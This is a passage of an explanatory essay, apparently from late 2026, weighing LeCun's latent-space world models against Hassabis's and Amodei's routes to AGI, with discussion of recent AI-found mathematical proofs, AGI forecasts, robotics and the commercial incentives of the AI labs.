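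Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to the same robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2-AC also tried ten times as many movements in each round, so it was about 150 times faster for each movement it considered. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of the field, describes the speed advantage as 15-fold, which leaves out the extra movements. This comparison is the best evidence for LeCun's claim that an agent should not plan in pictures, although it involved only one video model, which was not designed for planning.

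The experiment is much weaker evidence about long-term planning. The planner looked only one movement ahead. For pick-and-place tasks, people did the higher-level planning by supplying intermediate pictures of the object in the gripper and then near its destination. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. In one test, the movement the model ranked best was in the right direction but only about half as long as it should have been.

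### What has followed from LeCun's side

AMI has revealed little. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and a member of the V-JEPA 2 team, told a conference in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. A speaker from AMI argued at ICML in July that JEPAs have a structural advantage over generative world models, as 雷峰网 reported in *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

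More can be learned from papers by LeCun's academic collaborators. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote under his New York University affiliation, found a simpler way to prevent collapse. Their loss has two terms:

loss = prediction error + λ × (departure of the latent states from a bell-shaped spread)

If the encoder gave every image the same numbers, the second term would be large. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder and is competitive with it on simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position. Its prediction error is also high when a video shows something physically implausible. Maes and colleagues note that its errors still accumulate over longer plans.

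In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) have since trained a single JEPA both to suggest actions and to predict their results. The model can act on its suggestions directly or check several of them in its latent space first. AlphaGo similarly used a network to propose moves and a search to test them. This similarity suggests that LeCun's approach and DeepMind's older work are closer than the public argument makes them seem.

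The general case for JEPAs remains unproven. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study in which training a network to predict, rather than to reconstruct the image, made its latent states more useful for choosing actions. But *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not show JEPAs beating other methods at controlling an agent. Predicting latent states seems to be a good way to begin training, but the model still needs help connecting those states to actions and goals afterward.

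A standard JEPA also handles uncertainty poorly. It predicts one latent state, whereas a world model is usually defined as giving a probability for each possible outcome. If a cup at the edge of a table has an even chance of falling, a single prediction may be somewhere between a cup on the table and a cup on the floor, which is no use to a planner. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, a version of JEPA that handles several possible futures has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

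### Hassabis's reply

When Hassabis argued against LeCun's view to Kantrowitz, he relied mostly on the record of foundation models. He said his teams kept finding ways to "wring more juice out of the existing architectures and data" in the first stage of training, in later training and in reasoning, despite worries that training data was running out. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected progress to stop, but it doesn't answer LeCun's objection about pixels, because a method can keep improving and still be a wasteful way to learn physics.

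Hassabis doesn't have to defend pixel prediction, however. MuZero planned in latent states years before V-JEPA 2, and nothing he said at Davos commits Google to generating video of every future that an agent considers. LeCun's side has also found a use for language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, and suggested that future robots should take their goals in words instead of pictures. Their system would then look much like the hybrid Hassabis favours. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether most of the reasoning happens in the language model or the world model.

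LeCun has the harder case to make on that question. A latent planner that can move cups is still far from able to plan a degree, and a goal like "a better job in ten years" can't be given to it as a photograph. He needs to show that a JEPA can find its own intermediate goals, and that its abstractions extend to things like exams and employers, which LLMs have already learned a lot about.

Google still has to show that language models and world models work better together. It has yet to publish a system in which Gemini does better at long real-world tasks by comparing imagined trajectories in a learned world model than it would by reasoning in words with the same computing power. Hassabis has since moved his AGI forecast earlier, which leaves less time to show this. By October 2026 he thought AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI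 dès 2028* (2026).

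## Could language models reach AGI without a separate world model?

On the Davos panel, Dario Amodei described a route to AGI that does not require building a world model first. AI companies would train models that are good at programming and AI research, use them to produce the next generation faster, and repeat the process. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. A year earlier he had predicted a model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he did not expect that prediction to be far off.

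Amodei did not mention world models on the panel, but his argument suggests that it may not matter much which parts are missing today. Automated researchers may invent a world model sooner than people would if AGI needs one, or reach AGI without one if it doesn't. In the first case, Hassabis would still be right about what AGI needs but would have less reason to work on it now. A third possibility is that a language model could write a simulator whenever it needs to predict something.

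### How much faster the loop can run

The time saved depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can't reduce the total time below what the other parts take. Suppose a new model takes a year, half of it spent on programming and analysis and half on waiting for chips and training runs. If AI does the first half ten times faster, the total falls to 6.6 months, and no further speedup of that half could bring it below six. Amodei accepted this limit, and named chip manufacturing and training time as parts of the loop that AI can't simply speed up. He still found it very hard to see how the process could take longer than a few years.

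Hassabis objected that natural science needs experiments and robotics needs hardware. This means that s in the formula is small in those fields. If experiments take 90% of a project's time and AI does the rest ten times faster, a year's work still takes about eleven months. He said the open question was how far engineering and mathematics could go towards solving the natural sciences.

His own career offers evidence on both sides. In a conversation at Stanford's business school (transcript in McDowell, 2026), he said that finding one protein's structure used to take years and that AlphaFold could do it in seconds. AI can therefore replace some experiments altogether. But AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over fifty years. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis runs, split off from DeepMind in 2021 to build on that work. In October 2026 it was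 still planning its first human trial, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (The Paper, 2026).

Amodei's argument is more convincing inside the AI companies, where much of the work is programming. Hassabis agreed that something of the kind had begun, and in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), from May, he called it "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models had played a significant role in supervising training. That training run, the company's largest ever, used more than 100,000 graphics processors, so the hardware limit still applies.

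The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author moved their median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update changed the dates only slightly. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance at between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

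Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one lab. This is directly relevant to Amodei's loop, but it measures the effect on AI research, where s is large, not how quickly the loop would produce a robot that can clear a kitchen.

### The Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT

Mathematics is a good test of how far reasoning can go without physical simulation, because a proof doesn't depend on how objects move. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this function is the sum

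ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying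 that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

AI needed less help with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The problem called 3-SAT has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find out whether any set of answers satisfies every condition. Trying every set can take 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that the hardest cases would always take at least about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero.

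OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, with a Lean proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own proof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input.

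These results show that AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work there is without simulating anything physical. They also count against the idea that language models can't sustain a long argument. But they are weaker evidence about long plans in the world, because of the way errors compound. Suppose a model wrote each line of the Riemann proof correctly with probability 0.999999. Without any checking, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would be

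0.999999^17,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−8

Lean checks each line of a proof, so a model can try again when a line fails. It defines exactly which steps are allowed, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo. Someone planning to spend four years on a degree has no such rules to check the plan against, and can't find out in advance whether it will work.

Hassabis had expected faster progress where answers can be checked, so the results of 2026 fit his view as well as Amodei's. He was less careful when he gave the panel "NP-hard domains" as an example of where checking is difficult. 3-SAT is a standard NP-hard problem, and although finding a solution is slow, anyone can check a proposed one by going through the conditions one at a time.

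### New questions and the Einstein Test

Neither result meets the standard Hassabis set in January. He told Kantrowitz that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve", referring to the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AGI would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory of physics. Both results concern hypotheses that people proposed. Riemann stated his in the 19th century, and computer scientists formulated the one about 3-SAT. According to Fried, GPT-6 Astra also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, but people had posed that question too.

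The closest case is probably the Riemann proof itself. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof may well have needed new ideas, which mathematicians often value more than the conclusion. If it contains a method that opens up a new field, it would come close to what Hassabis asked for. Mathematicians have had less than two weeks to study the 76,000-line version that Michael Rubinstein checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

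Hassabis has long graded creativity in this way. At Stanford he described the strategies AlphaGo invented in 2016 as a novel idea, but added that there were further levels of creativity. In February, three months before that conversation, he had proposed a more specific test for the top level. Kanchwala calls it the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon'*. In the version 程 (2026) describes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a system receives only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and has to derive what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and his explanation of the photoelectric effect.

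Nobody can give this test to Claude or GPT-6, because both have been trained on text about relativity. A lab would have to train a new model on old texts alone, and there may not be enough of them. The test also mixes problems physicists had already posed with ones they hadn't. In 1900 they already knew about the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion and were looking for explanations.

The test has little to do with the world models that Google builds. A model trained on video learns how things move at everyday speeds. At 30 metres a second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, relativity slows a clock by roughly five parts in a thousand trillion, so such videos would give a system no reason to doubt Newton. Einstein did use imagined scenes, such as chasing a beam of light, but that scene troubled him because it conflicted with Maxwell's equations, which a language model can read. A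 system might therefore pass Hassabis's hardest test of scientific creativity with no better intuitive physics than today's chatbots.

### OpenAI's lower bar

OpenAI has long defined AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A system could meet this definition without inventing a new genre of art or running like an athlete.

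In late 2025, Altman said he wished everyone would agree that AGI had already passed. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied more vaguely that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

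The case against a separate world model is much stronger under OpenAI's definition, because so much paid work is done on computers. Software may even supply some of the physical knowledge this work requires. OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a three-dimensional city in a game engine, and use design programs to make an animated car transmission. A model that can do this could also write a short program to calculate where a pushed cup will stop, instead of learning the answer from video. That program would be an explicit world model, used temporarily to answer one question.

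A simulator would help a language model most where people already have good equations. A program can calculate how a cup slides once someone has measured the friction, but nobody has equations that reliably predict how a shopper will react to a price or a child to a stranger. An animation of a transmission can also look right even when the forces in it are wrong. And a simulator helps only if the model uses it well, which several earlier models did not do in the *PhysMent* experiments.

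Hassabis uses the human brain as his standard for AGI. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed, he said the brain is the only existence proof we have that general intelligence is possible. This is a good reason to ask that AGI match what brains can do, but a weaker reason to expect it to work as brains do, because an existence proof doesn't rule out other ways to achieve general intelligence.

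### Robots in late 2026

If AGI includes physical skill, as Hassabis thinks it must, no company was close to it in 2026. In August, 新浪网 reported, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said that poor generalization was the biggest bottleneck for AI in robots. In other words, robots still cope badly with objects and places their training did not cover. Unitree was working on AI models to fix this. The same month, Jiang reported that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks people are interested in alternatives like world models because language models were never designed for everyday jobs such as folding clothes.

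On the January panel, Hassabis said robotics might have its "breakout moment" by the time the three speakers met again a year later. Wang's account suggests that this had not happened by August.

Poor generalization doesn't prove that robots need a better world model. A robot may fail to fold an unfamiliar shirt because it predicts the cloth badly, but it may also have clumsy fingers or no sense of touch. Robots are still a difficulty for Amodei's argument. Automated researchers could write better simulators and find learning methods that need fewer attempts, but engineers would have to test the results on real machines. An arm that takes a minute over each attempt can make at most 1,440 attempts a day, however good its software is.

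### What Hassabis has said since January

Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he did at Davos. In May, at Google's developer conference, he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, because he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. In the conversation at Stanford that same week, which the school published on 18 June, he said 2030, give or take a year, and explained that AI agents and their use of tools had become useful.

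Hassabis did not mention world models at Stanford, but he said that almost the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers worked for language, and that a system could learn language from the internet "without having to act in the world". In 2025 he had told Fridman about a similar surprise, that video models seemed to pick up intuitive physics just by watching. Both times, machines learned more from recorded data than he had expected them to learn without acting. This is a good reason to be cautious about any claim that AGI needs a particular component, including his claim that it needs world models.

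He explained the surprise partly by how much language contains about the world, as he had to Fry, and partly by feedback from human testers. People who approve or reject a model's answers pass on a little of their own experience, though in what he called "a very low bandwidth way". A yes or no carries at most one bit, so a million of these judgements contain at most 125 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. If he is right that so little feedback helps, a language model may need less direct experience than one would think, though that amount of data could not teach a robot how wet glass feels.

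Elsewhere he continued to say that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world". He told Semafor this at the May conference, where he also said he could imagine a system planning with visuals instead of text. He repeated the point about the physical world at Cannes on 23 June, a date given by Marketing Edge. The introduction to 凤凰网's transcript says that models which improve themselves through text and code alone cannot reach AGI. That is stronger than his recorded answer, in which he said that his company was backing several routes.

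In July he published an essay on safeguards. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes his phrase about a "precious window before AGI arrives". On 5 August Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In a note to staff, quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he said that AGI felt "close at hand". Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Nolan reported. Hassabis therefore still works on AGI strategy but no longer runs the development of Gemini, the model he wanted everything to merge into.

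In October he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years. According to The Paper, his definition of AGI had not changed. InternetUA (2026), in *«Це вже скоро»*, adds that he thought AGI would differ from today's models in its ability to think consistently and offer original ideas. Neither The Paper nor 程 mentions world models when describing the interview.

| 2026 | When he expected AGI | What he said about the physical world |
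|---|---|---|
| January, Davos | Even odds by 2030; five to ten years | A world model is "essential" |
| May, Google's conference | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | AGI must understand it |
| May, Stanford | 2030, give or take a year | Language needed less contact with it than he expected |
| June, Cannes | Two to five years | A complete AGI must understand it |
| October, The Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Not mentioned in The Paper or 程 |

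The Cannes figure comes from The AI Corner's summary. Hassabis's date for AGI has moved by one or two years, even though his estimate fell from "five to ten" years to "two to three". In January he put even odds on AGI by the end of 2030, and two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029.

Hassabis last clearly said that AGI must understand the physical world at Cannes. He doesn't retract this in any of these reports, so he probably still believes it. But a version of Gemini trained on enough video could meet that requirement by itself, so neither this statement nor his words at Davos commit him to a separate world model.

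When Hassabis explained in May why he had grown more confident, he talked about agents and tools, which are mostly advances in language models. If he thought the main obstacle was building a good enough world model, these advances should not have changed his forecast much, unless he also expects them to help build one.

### Who gains from each answer

Most of the parties to this dispute sell the thing they say leads to AGI. Google sells language models and world models, and Hassabis says AGI needs the abilities of both. By August, Google's position in language models had weakened. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic.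 This gives Google an obvious reason to hope that AGI takes more than a good language model.

Anthropic has a reason to hope that AGI doesn't need a separate world model. Coding is its main strength, and Amodei told the panel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. He was also raising money at the time. An argument that coding will soon lead to AGI would appeal to customers and investors.

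OpenAI once had a legal reason to be careful with the term "AGI", because its contract with Microsoft attached consequences to reaching it. Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggered those consequences. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

Hassabis has questioned his rivals' motives. If AGI were really around the corner, he asked Kantrowitz, "why would you bother with ads then?" He said Google had no plans at the moment to put ads in the Gemini app. At Stanford he suggested that some of the industry's overconfident messages might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. His own argument is open to the same suspicion, because his company sells Genie, a world model.

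On the panel, Hassabis allowed that world models might be needed only if self-improvement did not succeed on its own. This is better evidence than a statement that served his interests, because rivals were then ahead of Google in coding, the skill that self-improvement depends on most. Alphabet has since invested in self-improvement as well. It is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left Google in August to start. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.
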